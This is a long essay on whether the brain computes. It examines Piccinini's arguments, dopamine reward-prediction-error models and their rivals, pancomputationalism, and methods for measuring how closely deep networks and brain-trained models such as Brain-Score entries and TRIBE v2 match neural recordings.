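1. A rule-governed functional mechanism with medium flexibility is a computing mechanism.
2. The architecture of the brain's cognitive systems is, at least in part, a mechanism of this kind.
3. Therefore that architecture is, at least in part, computational.

A functional mechanism is one that serves a purpose, and a rule is any mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs. The first premise follows from most accounts of physical computation, though Maley rejects the idea behind it. Piccinini relies mainly on computational neuroscience to support the second. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron and more than a hundred neurotransmitters, yet neuroscientists have found principles that leave out most of this detail and relate, for example, the frequency of incoming spikes to the frequency of outgoing ones.

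He also cites deep networks as evidence for the second premise. In his view, they match some human capacities by reproducing principles that neuroscientists discovered, even though their hardware is physically very different from neural tissue. If the same principles work in silicon, they do not depend on ions and neurotransmitters.

A deep network's performance supports the second premise only if the network works on the same principles as the brain in the relevant respects, which researchers have to establish separately. A network that recognised faces by a method the brain does not use would show that face recognition is multiply realizable, but not whether the brain's own method depends on its medium. Similarly, the artificial heart mentioned earlier is made of different materials from a natural one but still has to pump blood.

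Piccinini's other argument concerns how complicated the brain's handling of information is.

1. Beyond a certain degree of complexity, only computation can process information.
2. What the brain's cognitive systems do with information is beyond that degree.
3. So the neural processes involved are computations.

Colombo and Piccinini give an example of the kind of processing involved. Someone who believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming, and that methane is a greenhouse gas, should conclude that methane causes global warming. Some physical process in the person's head must lead reliably from states with the first two contents to a state with the third, and it must work for other contents too. Computers can do this, and Piccinini supports the first premise by saying that computation is the only known physical process that can.

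That is a fair summary of the findings so far, but someone could still find another process. The premise also does not specify how much complexity is required. The metal strip in a thermostat carries information about temperature and uses it to switch the heating, but few people would call that computing. Large language models support the argument less than one might expect, because they show that computation is sufficient for a great deal of language processing, while the premise is that computation is necessary.

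### Dopamine and reward prediction error

The modelling argument requires a model that does more than imitate behaviour, and the best candidate is a theory of how animals learn from rewards. *Learning temporal relationships between symbols with Laplace Neural Manifolds* calls the link between this theory and dopamine "one of the great triumphs of computational neuroscience", but also reports that the theory faces increasing difficulties.

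The algorithm at its centre, temporal difference learning, came from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in the early 1980s. They took their inspiration from the behaviour of animals, and engineers went on to use it in many applications. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of all the reward still to come, in which later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

V(t) = expected value of r(t) + γr(t + 1) + γ²r(t + 2) + …

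Here r(t) is the reward at time t. To check this estimate directly, the learner would have to wait until every reward had arrived and remember which of its earlier estimates to correct. But if the estimates are right, the value now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. Any mismatch is an error that the learner can use almost at once:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 follows one step later. Suppose also that γ is 0.9 and that each error moves the estimate for its moment by half the error. On the first trial all estimates are 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the estimate for the moment of the juice rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error at the light is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. After long training the estimates settle at 1 for the juice and 0.9 for the light. The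 estimate for the moment before the light stays at 0 because no earlier signal predicts the light.

| Trial | Error as the light appears | Error between light and juice | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared errors like these with recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the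 neurons' firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and no stimulus marked it.

The error formula accounts for all three patterns and for an older finding about rats. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The light already fully predicts the food, so the food causes no error and the rat's predictions do not change.

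The fit had limits even in 1997. The responses occurred in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons. Novel stimuli also excited the cells the first few times they appeared, which the formula alone does not explain. To make the model predict the time of the juice, Schultz and colleagues gave the light a separate adjustable weight for every moment after it appeared. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how a brain keeps track of a stimulus for that long.

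They also listed what a nervous system would need in order to produce and use such an error:

- access to the value of the reward;
- a signal for how the prediction is changing;
- a place where the two add together;
- a route by which the result can reach the areas that make the predictions and alter their connections.

The anatomy looked suitable because inputs from many regions converge on the dopamine neurons, and the neurons' outputs spread widely. The model included the assumption that these inputs carry the change in prediction.

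Later experiments made the task harder by hiding information from the animal. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018), mice received rewards whose size depended on the current block of trials. Every trial began with the same odour, so a mouse could infer which kind of block it was in only from recent rewards. On the second trial of a block, the dopamine response did not rise steadily with the size of the reward. A standard model could not reproduce this pattern, but a model that computed its errors from the probabilities of the different kinds of block could.

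*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) reports a similar result for mice choosing between two options whose quality switched at random. The researchers first compared many models on the animals' choices alone. The models that did best, which updated probabilities by Bayes' rule, also matched the dopamine measurements best. This is better evidence than a fit to one set of data, because choices and dopamine release are separate measurements.

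### A rival algorithm

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a different explanation of the dopamine signal. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes it as a causal learning model, and its full name is "adjusted net contingency for causal relations", or ANCCR. A temporal difference learner looks forward from a cue and predicts the reward. An ANCCR learner waits for a reward and then looks back to see which cue came before it. It converts what it has learned into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

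p(reward given cue) = p(cue given reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

For example, suppose an animal hears 20 tones and gets 10 rewards in an hour, and a tone comes before 9 of the rewards. The chance that a tone came before a given reward is then 0.9. Multiplying this by 10/20, the ratio of rewards to tones, gives 0.45, the chance that a tone will be followed by a reward.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested the two accounts by varying the time between rewards. Thirsty mice heard a brief tone and then received sugar water. The next tone came after about one minute for one group and about ten minutes for another. The one-minute group needed 94 pairings on average to learn the association and the ten-minute group needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone scaled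 the same way, appearing after 36 pairings in the one-minute group and 3.6 in the ten-minute group. Mice that had one-minute gaps but only six pairings a day learned as slowly per pairing as other one-minute mice, so having fewer rewards a day did not explain the ten-minute group's faster learning per pairing.

ANCCR implies this result because it updates the association only when a reward arrives. To draw on the same span of past experience however often rewards come, it must give each update more weight when rewards are rare. Temporal difference models have no such rule. The version that Burke and colleagues tested needed more total time to learn as the gaps grew, whatever settings they tried, and adding the rule by hand gave only an approximate fit. The proportional rule did not hold for the mice either when the gaps were an hour long, since they learned in 3.6 pairings rather than the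 1.3 it implied.

Other evidence favours prediction errors. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian, Burrell and colleagues gave mice rewards beyond those that followed a cue. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another cue preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. Qian and colleagues concluded that the results conflict with the new causal model. A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), went further, saying the results reaffirm the temporal difference account.

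*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that this is premature. When every reward follows some cue, mice may come to treat the cues as alike and learn that cues in general precede rewards, which would protect the original association. The dispute remains open, and neither side yet has a model that accounts for all of these experiments.

Both sides of this dispute propose algorithms. If ANCCR is correct, a celebrated specific hypothesis is false, but the general thesis of computationalism is unaffected. Computationalists may find that reassuring, but these experiments only test one algorithm against another. They do not test whether the midbrain computes at all, since dopamine neurons could behave in a lawful way that an algorithm describes without anything in the midbrain computing.

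### Models of storms

Modelling the brain successfully is not enough to show that it computes. Meteorologists' models of storms also fit a wide range of data and make new predictions, so the same argument would imply that storms compute.

Colombo and Piccinini reply that climate modellers do not claim that the atmosphere calculates anything, whereas modellers of the mind usually offer their models as approximations of computations that the brain itself carries out. On this view, the claim that dopamine neurons compute an error is part of a temporal difference model, so the model's success supports that claim.

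As it stands, this reply assumes what it should prove. Two neuroscientists could use the same equation for dopamine firing but interpret it differently. One believes that the neurons compute the error, while the other believes only that their firing rises and falls as the equation describes. Both predict the same bursts and pauses on every trial, so recordings of this kind cannot favour either view. The first scientist adds the claim about computation to the equation, and the equation's success does not automatically support that claim.

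Colombo and Piccinini challenge the second scientist to explain why computational models of the brain work so well if the brain does not compute. The second scientist can give the meteorologist's answer. Storm models work because their equations describe what causes what in a storm, and equations can do the same for a brain.

Still, the dopamine system differs from a storm in ways that do not depend on what anyone attributes to it. Pressure in a storm model stands for pressure in the storm, but according to the hypothesis, the firing rate of dopamine neurons varies with something quite different from itself, the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The animal also seems to use this signal, whereas no part of a storm uses a fall in pressure to correct a forecast. Schultz and colleagues cite experiments in which rats pressed a bar to stimulate pathways associated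 with dopamine neurons, and others in which drugs that block dopamine receptors slowed learning.

Even this is not quite enough, as the float valve in a water tank shows. The valve's position varies with the gap between the water level and the full mark, and the flow it allows reduces that gap. An engineer can describe the valve with an equation that has an error term, but its job is to let in water, and letting in something else would not do that job. A defender of the dopamine case has to show that the neurons' job concerns the size of the error and not the particular chemical that carries it.

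Colombo and Piccinini describe a similar model of honeybees, which use the nectar they find to learn which colours of flower to visit. The relevant circuit in the bee's brain depends on octopamine, a different chemical from the one in the monkey model. If the model is right about both bees and monkeys, two nervous systems use the same kind of error with different chemical messengers. This suggests that the process has medium flexibility, though both chemicals may have properties that the process requires. The modelling argument therefore needs independent evidence that the process it describes has medium flexibility. Piccinini's argument from medium flexibility needs the same evidence.

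A related objection to the argument from AI is that a machine that simulates thinking may not think, just as a computer simulation of a tornado cannot uproot a house. But simulating some activities amounts to doing them, as when a program that simulates long division actually divides. Whether thinking is more like division or more like a tornado is close to the question at issue, so neither side can assume an answer. The argument from AI does not need an answer if it concerns only capacities that a machine either has or lacks, such as translating a sentence or planning a route. It then supports the narrower conclusion that computation can produce those capacities.

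### Whether almost anything computes

A more radical objection is that "the brain computes" is true but empty, because everything computes. In Putnam's argument, mentioned earlier, a rock warms in the sun for four minutes and passes through physical states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, none of which recurs. A simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we say that the rock is in state A whenever it is in p₁ or p₃, and in state B whenever it is in p₂ or p₄, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. Other labellings would make it go through the steps of other machines.

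Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system performs every computation. If it were true, the hypothesis about dopamine would be uninformative, since a rock would compute reward prediction errors too. A milder view, limited pancomputationalism, holds that every physical system performs some computation. This allows brains and rocks to perform different computations, but it makes the generic thesis that the brain computes much less interesting.

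John Searle objects that the symbols a computer manipulates exist only relative to an observer, because nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0. For example, a circuit may output a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high means 1 and low means 0, the circuit computes AND. With the meanings reversed, the same circuit computes OR, because its output is low, which now means 1, whenever at least one input is low.

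Defenders of the causal answer, including Jack Copeland and David Chalmers, hold that a machine computes only if it would also have behaved as the computation specifies in a different state or with a different input. The labels on the rock cover only the four states it actually passed through. If a cloud had cooled it after two minutes, it would have entered a state with no label, and we could not use the alternating machine to predict what came next. Dopamine neurons meet this requirement much better, because the models specify what the neurons would do if the juice did not come or if extra rewards arrived, and experimenters can test those predictions.

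Ma and Kanai (2026) use the same idea against Searle in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. Their subject is consciousness, but their distinction between interpretation and implementation applies to computation generally. Interpretation is the labelling an observer supplies, while implementation is the causal organisation the system has anyway, which shows in how it responds to interventions. They accept that one changing voltage could be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a list of share prices, but they deny that this makes the circuit's organisation a matter of opinion, since relabelling a voltage does not change which other parts of the circuit it switches. By this standard, the circuit above has one organisation, whether people call it AND or OR.

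The causal answer rules out computation in the rock but not in the storm, because the storm would also have developed differently over a warmer sea, just as the meteorologist's equations describe. Someone who accepts only the causal answer may therefore have to admit that storms compute something, which is limited pancomputationalism again.

The mechanistic answer excludes the storm because a storm has no function. The stomach is a harder case because it has one. Mechanists can point out that the stomach's function is to break down food, which requires food, whereas the function of a neural signal may depend only on its frequency or timing. But Colombo and Piccinini concede that philosophers still disagree about what biological functions are and how to discover them. A mechanist therefore has to argue for the brain's function from biology and cannot infer it from a successful equation.

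Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, suggests another constraint that might help. A system is "enbrained" to the degree that the major parts of its algorithm each run on particular pieces of hardware, which stay the same each time and are dedicated to that system. This constraint would rule out an arbitrary labelling that assigns a role to one part of a rock now and to another part a moment later. Brains meet it fairly well, since the same circuits tend to serve similar functions for years, but ordinary computers meet it badly because they use their processors for one task after another. It would be odd to make enbrainment a condition of computing, because ordinary computers are the clearest examples of things that compute. It may do better as a condition on having a mind. Shiller allows that it is not completely clear that minds compute.

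### How much of the brain the argument covers

If the causal and mechanistic answers hold, "the dopamine system computes an error" is a claim that could have been false, and there is reasonable evidence for it or something similar. Colombo and Piccinini take the success of such specific hypotheses to indicate only that "at least one important thing the nervous system does is computing". They add that dopamine has other functions elsewhere in the nervous system, so even this example does not show that everything dopamine does is part of a computation.

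Even if the brain computes, not every process in it has to be a computation. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini gives the example of temperature regulation, which happens in every artificial computer but isn't part of what it computes. The brain likewise has to supply itself with blood and clear away waste. Deciding whether a particular process is a computation requires evidence about that process.

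At most, the argument shows that some of what the brain does is computation. Piccinini wants to defend the broader claim that most cognitive processes are. To support that claim, researchers would need cases like the dopamine one for memory, planning, language and much else, but few of these have a signal that anyone can record from single cells and compare with one short equation. For most of them, the available models are large trained networks. Piccinini warns that however closely a model matches people's behaviour, its success cannot by itself establish which architecture or algorithm the brain uses, so evidence on that has to come from inside the brain.

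## How a model's likeness to the brain is measured

To find out whether a network works like the brain internally, researchers give both the same stimuli and compare the resulting activity. They can read the activity of every unit in the network, but they have only a noisy sample of the brain's activity. That sample may come from electrodes at a few hundred sites, a microscope aimed at thousands of cells that glow when active, or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that nerve activity causes. Because no unit naturally corresponds to a particular cell, researchers also need a way to relate the two sets of activity, and they mostly use encoding models or representational similarity analysis.

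### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts a cell's response from a weighted sum of the activity of many units. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They show an animal or a person a set of images and record how each cell responds. With fMRI, they record the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue.
2. They run the same images through a trained network without changing its weights, and note the activity of the units in one layer.
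3. Using some of the images, they find the weights that best convert the units' activity into the cell's response.
4. They use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining images and compare the predictions with the recordings.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B. One image gives A an activity of 1 and B an activity of 0, and the cell fires 4 spikes. A second image does the reverse, and the cell fires 1 spike. A third gives both units an activity of 1, and the cell fires 5 spikes. Weights of 4 for A and 1 for B fit all three images. If a new image gives A an activity of 2 and B an activity of 1, the encoding model predicts 4 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 spikes.

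The test on new images is essential because real layers have hundreds or thousands of units. With at least as many weights as images, a regression can fit almost any set of responses, including pure noise, but it will then predict new responses badly. Doerig and colleagues note that researchers usually constrain the weights as well, to reduce this overfitting. Researchers use a weighted sum because a second deep network, if used to convert unit activity into responses, might perform the computation that they wanted to credit to the first.

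Researchers can repeat the procedure for every layer to see which one predicts an area best. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* reports such a comparison for the primary visual cortex, or V1, using a network with 16 convolutional layers. The first layer predicted 31% of the variance that a model could have predicted, and the fifth predicted 51.6%. Later layers did progressively worse. This is roughly what we would expect if the network and the visual system process images in a similar order, since V1 is an early stage but not the first. However, the basic method does not require a similar order, so it would allow an early layer of a network to explain a late area of the brain.

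Some researchers go further and use a network to design an image that should strongly excite a chosen cell, then show the image to the animal. Doerig and colleagues value this test because it intervenes on the brain instead of only looking for correlations.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis compares which stimuli produce similar activity in the brain with which do so in the network, without matching units to cells. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. Researchers take the pattern of activity that each stimulus produces across a brain region and calculate how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of stimuli. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, which is 0 when they are perfectly correlated. Researchers do the same for a layer of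 the network and then correlate the two lists of dissimilarities.

Four pictures make six pairs. These invented figures show a brain region and a network layer that both separate animals from vehicles:

| Pair | Dissimilarity in the brain | Rank | Dissimilarity in the network | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Car and truck | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
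| Cat and car | 0.9 | 4 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Cat and truck | 1.0 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Dog and truck | 1.1 | 6 | 0.8 | 6 |

The two rankings differ only on the fourth and fifth pairs, and their correlation is 0.94. Nili and colleagues recommend comparing ranks because a brain scanner may stretch or compress the true distances between patterns but is more likely to preserve their order.

The list of pairs is the same whether the activity comes from neurons, voxels or artificial units. As *Representational geometry* points out, this makes it easy to compare two regions, two people or two species, as well as a brain and a model. However, the method describes a whole population of cells and does not show what any single cell does.

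It also has a technical weakness that Doerig and colleagues explain. If an engineer doubles a unit's activity and halves its outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same, but the unit counts for more in the dissimilarities, so the similarity score changes. Many researchers therefore reweight the network's activity to best match the brain, using separate images for the fitting. That makes the method more like an encoding model. Doerig and colleagues add that it sometimes fails to distinguish between networks with different architectures.

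### The noise ceiling

A cell does not respond exactly the same way each time an animal sees the same image. No model that receives only the image can predict this variation, so even a perfect model would not correlate perfectly with the recordings. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach with a given set of recordings.

Researchers estimate how reliably a neuron responds by repeating stimuli. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes recordings from 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex of six mice. The mice saw tens of thousands of images, 500 of them ten times each. The researchers used the repeated images for testing and analysed only the 14,504 neurons that responded to them reliably. The model's scores therefore describe about half of the recorded neurons, and these data don't show how well it would predict the others.

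Suppose that 56.25% of the variance in a cell's recorded responses is repeatable when the same images are shown again, and the rest is noise. A perfect model would explain all of the repeatable variance and none of the noise, so its predictions would correlate with the recordings at √0.5625 = 0.75, which is the ceiling. A model whose predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.45 reaches 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 of the attainable correlation.

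The share of variance a model explains is the square of its correlation, so this model explains 0.45² = 0.2025 of the total variance and 0.2025/0.5625 = 0.36 of the explainable variance. One researcher could therefore report a score of 0.6, another 36% and a third 20% for the same model and cell. Researchers use both corrected measures. Gütlin and colleagues, for example, divide correlations by the ceiling in one analysis and explained variance by the squared ceiling in another.

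In representational similarity analysis, researchers can estimate the ceiling from how closely different people's brain data match. Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound. They get the upper bound by correlating each person's dissimilarities with the group average, which overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's own noise. They get the lower bound by leaving that person out of the average, which underestimates the ceiling because the average then rests on less data. The true ceiling should lie between the two. If the best model falls short of the ceiling, researchers need a better model. If a model reaches it but the ceiling is far below 1, they need better recordings, because they cannot tell from the present ones what the model still gets wrong.

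### The monkey visual cortex in 2014

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) made these comparisons prominent with results from monkeys. The study covered two areas on the route that the brain uses to recognise objects. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is at the top of this route, and V4 provides its main input. Earlier models predicted the responses of cells in V1 fairly well, but were much less successful with these higher areas.

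The experimenters implanted electrodes in two macaques and recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each object appeared on an unrelated background, and its position, size and angle varied widely. Each image stayed on the screen for a tenth of a second, and the experimenters averaged the firing over a similar period shortly afterwards.

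Yamins and colleagues then tested thousands of small convolutional networks on the same images. Each had one to three layers and 57 adjustable settings, such as the number of units and the size of their receptive fields. They measured how well each network sorted the objects into categories and how well an encoding model built on it predicted responses at the IT sites. Networks that categorised better also tended to predict the responses better. The correlation between the two scores was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks that a computer search had optimised for categorisation. The best of these optimised networks predicted the responses as well as the best networks from a search that optimised directly for predicting IT.

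They next built a larger network with four layers, using a different set of objects and backgrounds to choose its design. It matched the performance of the IT recordings at recognising objects. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the typical IT site, equivalent to about 0.7 of the attainable correlation. This was nearly twice the variance predicted by the best earlier model they tested. The layer below it predicted V4 best, at 51.7% of the explainable variance, compared with 34.1% for the best competing model.

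Yamins and colleagues tested whether the network predicted IT only because both distinguish faces from chairs. They calculated how well an imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of the categories would predict the cells' responses. This observer did significantly worse than the network in IT and explained almost nothing in V4, so the network must have captured something about the images that the category labels leave out.

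### Brain-Score

The results of a study like this depend on its animals, images and regression method, so it is hard to compare networks from different laboratories. Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, puts many networks through the same tests. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes it as a set of quantitative benchmarks, such as neural recordings, with a leaderboard of models. The original version averaged a network's scores for predicting V4, predicting IT and matching people's pattern of errors on individual images.

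This average makes models easy to rank but hides differences between them. A network that scores 0.6 on V4 and 0.4 on IT has the same average across the two areas as one with the scores reversed, although each most resembles the brain in a different area. A model's rank also depends on which recordings the organisers included.

The link between performance and likeness to the brain has not lasted. According to Doerig and colleagues, newer networks that perform better at their tasks do not predict neural firing better. When researchers also require a network's layers to match the visual areas in the right order, agreement has fallen in recent years. The 2014 result may have held because the networks of that time were no better than people at recognising objects. Once networks are good enough, further improvement may come from methods that the brain does not use.

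### Likeness without error signals from the top

Most of the networks in these comparisons learn by backpropagation through all their layers. Predictive Brain Networks, introduced earlier, block backpropagation's error signals between levels, so their scores help show whether likeness to the brain depends on those signals.

Gütlin and colleagues tested the new network against two strong rivals: ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, which had the best neural score for vision on Brain-Score in January 2025. They compared all the networks with fMRI recordings of people looking at 515 photographs, using representational similarity analysis with reweighting. Comparing the main version of the new network with each rival in seven visual regions gave 14 comparisons. It was significantly closer to the brain than the rival in seven of them and significantly further away in none.

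These rivals had learned from labelled photographs, whereas the new network had learned by predicting what came next in video, so the learning rule is only one of several possible reasons for the difference. Comparisons within the new family isolate the rule's effect better. Two versions with the same architecture let error signals pass between levels. Together they beat the standard networks in 16 of 28 comparisons and lost in two, much like the main version. Blocking the signals therefore seems to have reduced the network's likeness to the brain very little. By contrast, the two versions that subtract predictions from the input, as in Rao and Ballard's theory, won two of 28 comparisons and lost 21.

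Gütlin and colleagues also analyzed the network's predictions, which come from its decoders. To measure how much the decoders add, they used regression to predict brain responses from the encoders alone and then from the encoders and decoders together. In all seven brain regions, the main version's decoders added more than those of an untrained copy. In three regions, they also added more than those of a version trained by ordinary backpropagation.

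The network also reproduced a result about timing that an overall score would not capture. In an earlier experiment, monkeys had learned which face would follow another. When the experimenters broke the pattern, a lower face-processing area at first responded strongly to a face at an unexpected angle, but this response faded sooner than its response to an unexpected person. After the network was trained on similar sequences, its prediction errors changed over time in the same way. Researchers had interpreted the monkey result as a sign that predictions from higher areas reshape the responses of lower ones, and the network has connections that allow this.

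### Models trained on brain recordings

Researchers can achieve high scores more directly by training a network to predict brain activity. The leading example for single cells comes from the MICrONS project, in which researchers recorded from a mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of mouse vision built from recordings of about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice.

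The model has four parts. One uses the direction of the mouse's eyes to work out what it could see, and another takes in its running speed and pupil size. The "core" turns this information into visual features, and the "readout" combines those features to predict each neuron's activity. Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of responses recorded from eight mice watching natural video. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the other three parts.

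With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the model's predictions for the typical neuron exceeded 0.65 of the attainable correlation, or about 42% of the explainable variance. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do the same. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* explains such transfer between animals by citing findings that animals doing the same thing have similar patterns of activity across many neurons. A network that has learned these shared patterns needs to learn only how each new animal differs.

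Wang and colleagues also tested the model on still photographs, moving stripes, flashing dots, drifting noise and fields of moving dots, although every part of it had been trained only on natural video. It predicted responses to all of them better than the models trained on single mice. For neurons that responded much more strongly to lines at one angle than at others, the model's estimate of that angle typically differed from the measured one by 4 degrees.

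The model also contained some information about anatomy. The readout describes each neuron with 512 numbers. A simple classifier given only these numbers identified which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Cell types lie at different depths, and the recordings were noisier deeper in the tissue, so the numbers might have predicted cell type only because they reflected depth. Wang and colleagues found that the numbers still improved classification when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth.

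The most ambitious model of the whole human brain so far is TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents it as a way for researchers to test ideas about the brain without a volunteer for every experiment. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) explain that three existing AI models, whose weights stay fixed, process the video, sound and words of a stimulus. Another network, trained on brain scans, combines their internal activity over time and predicts fMRI responses at more than 20,000 points on the cortex and in several structures beneath it.

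The data are more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The training set included 25 people who each spent many hours in the scanner, four of them watching films and six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*. The other 695 were used to test the model. Without retraining, TRIBE v2 predicted a new group's average response better than most members' scans did. In the group with the clearest recordings, its predictions correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4, about twice the typical member's correlation. But one person's scan is very noisy, so predicting the average better than it does is much easier than reaching the noise ceiling. The main scores are also correlations not corrected for noise, so they cannot be compared with the 0.65 for mice.

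d'Ascoli and colleagues then ran classic experiments on the model instead of on people. When they gave it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, it predicted stronger activity in the areas that neuroscientists associate with each. It also predicted that sentences would engage the left half of the brain more than lists of words do. The model has clear limits. fMRI is far too slow to follow individual spikes, and the model treats the brain as a passive observer that never acts.

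In a small test, outside researchers gave TRIBE v2 the charts from an earlier study of how people's brains respond to different kinds of graph (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026, *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*). The model got the direction of 11 of the 14 reported effects right, mostly in visual areas. Guessing would have got about seven right, so this is moderately good evidence that the model works on unfamiliar material. The test did not require the model to predict the size of the effects.

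### Why the training matters to the argument

*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* uses the term "task-driven" for models whose features come from training on some other task, and "data-driven" for models trained directly on stimuli and the responses to them. The models above differ in how much of their structure comes from brain recordings:

| Model | What shaped the network | What researchers fitted to brain recordings |
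|---|---|---|
| Yamins and colleagues' network | Recognising objects | The weights that combine its units to predict each site |
| Predictive Brain Networks | Predicting the next input in a video | The reweighting before the comparison |
| Wang and colleagues' mouse model | Predicting neurons | The whole network |
| TRIBE v2 | Text, sound and video for the three input models; predicting fMRI for the rest | Everything after the input models |

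Wang and colleagues note that data-driven models now predict the visual cortex better than task-driven ones. This higher accuracy often makes data-driven models the better choice for neuroscience, but it does not make them better evidence for computationalism.

The argument from medium flexibility needs evidence that artificial networks and the brain share working principles. A data-driven model matches the brain because it was trained to. Its success shows that neural responses depend on stimuli in a regular way that a large network can learn. People who deny that the brain computes can accept this, just as they can accept a successful model of a storm without concluding that the storm computes.

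A task-driven network is trained without any information about neurons. If its middle layers still predict responses in V4 and its last layer predicts responses in IT, the match needs an explanation. Yamins and colleagues favour the view that the need to recognise objects, together with a layered architecture, shaped both the network and the visual cortex. If they are right, the two systems share features that help them do the task, which is the kind of evidence the argument requires. However, two systems can also produce similar responses by different computations.

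Some of the match is built in even here. Yamins and colleagues considered only convolutional networks, whose design was partly based on the visual cortex, and they used recordings to fit the final weights. Researchers can estimate how much of the match is built in by testing a network before training. The untrained Predictive Brain Network was no closer to the brain than PredNet, an older predictive coding network, while every trained version was closer than PredNet in all seven regions. In this case most of the likeness came from learning about video, which supports the argument more than a likeness built in by the designers would.

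Data-driven models can also match the brain in ways they were not trained to. The mouse model, for example, contains information about cell types, although its training data included no anatomy. This shows that a neuron's form is related to its visual responses. It is weaker evidence that the model's core works like the mouse's cortex, because any sufficiently accurate description of the responses might contain the same information.

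TRIBE v2 is a mixed case. Its three input models learned from text, sound and video without any brain data, and their internal activity helps predict brain scans, which is evidence of the task-driven kind. d'Ascoli and colleagues also tested a simpler version that predicts brain responses from the same inputs using only linear steps. That version scored lower than TRIBE v2, but its results are more relevant to computationalism because it had less freedom to fit the brain's responses.

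## Why a model that predicts the brain may compute differently

Two systems can take different steps to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. If the available data fit several accounts of those steps equally well, the data underdetermine the account. Underdetermination can undermine any inference from an encoding model's score to the brain's algorithm, as even a very small network shows.

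The exclusive-or network described earlier combines one unit for "x₁ but not x₂" with another for "x₂ but not x₁". A different network gets the same answers by subtracting the output of an AND unit from that of an OR unit. Suppose a brain uses the first network and a researcher models it with the second.

| x₁ | x₂ | Brain: x₁ but not x₂ | Brain: x₂ but not x₁ | Brain: sum | Model: OR | Model: AND | Model: OR − AND |
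|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the brain's two cells lie in the same fMRI voxel, the scan measures only their combined activity. An encoding model that gives OR a weight of 1 and AND a weight of −1 predicts this activity perfectly, although the brain contains no OR or AND units. Recordings from single cells would reveal the mistake. The OR and AND units each give the same response to (1, 0) as to (0, 1), so no weighted sum of them can predict a cell that responds to only one of those inputs.

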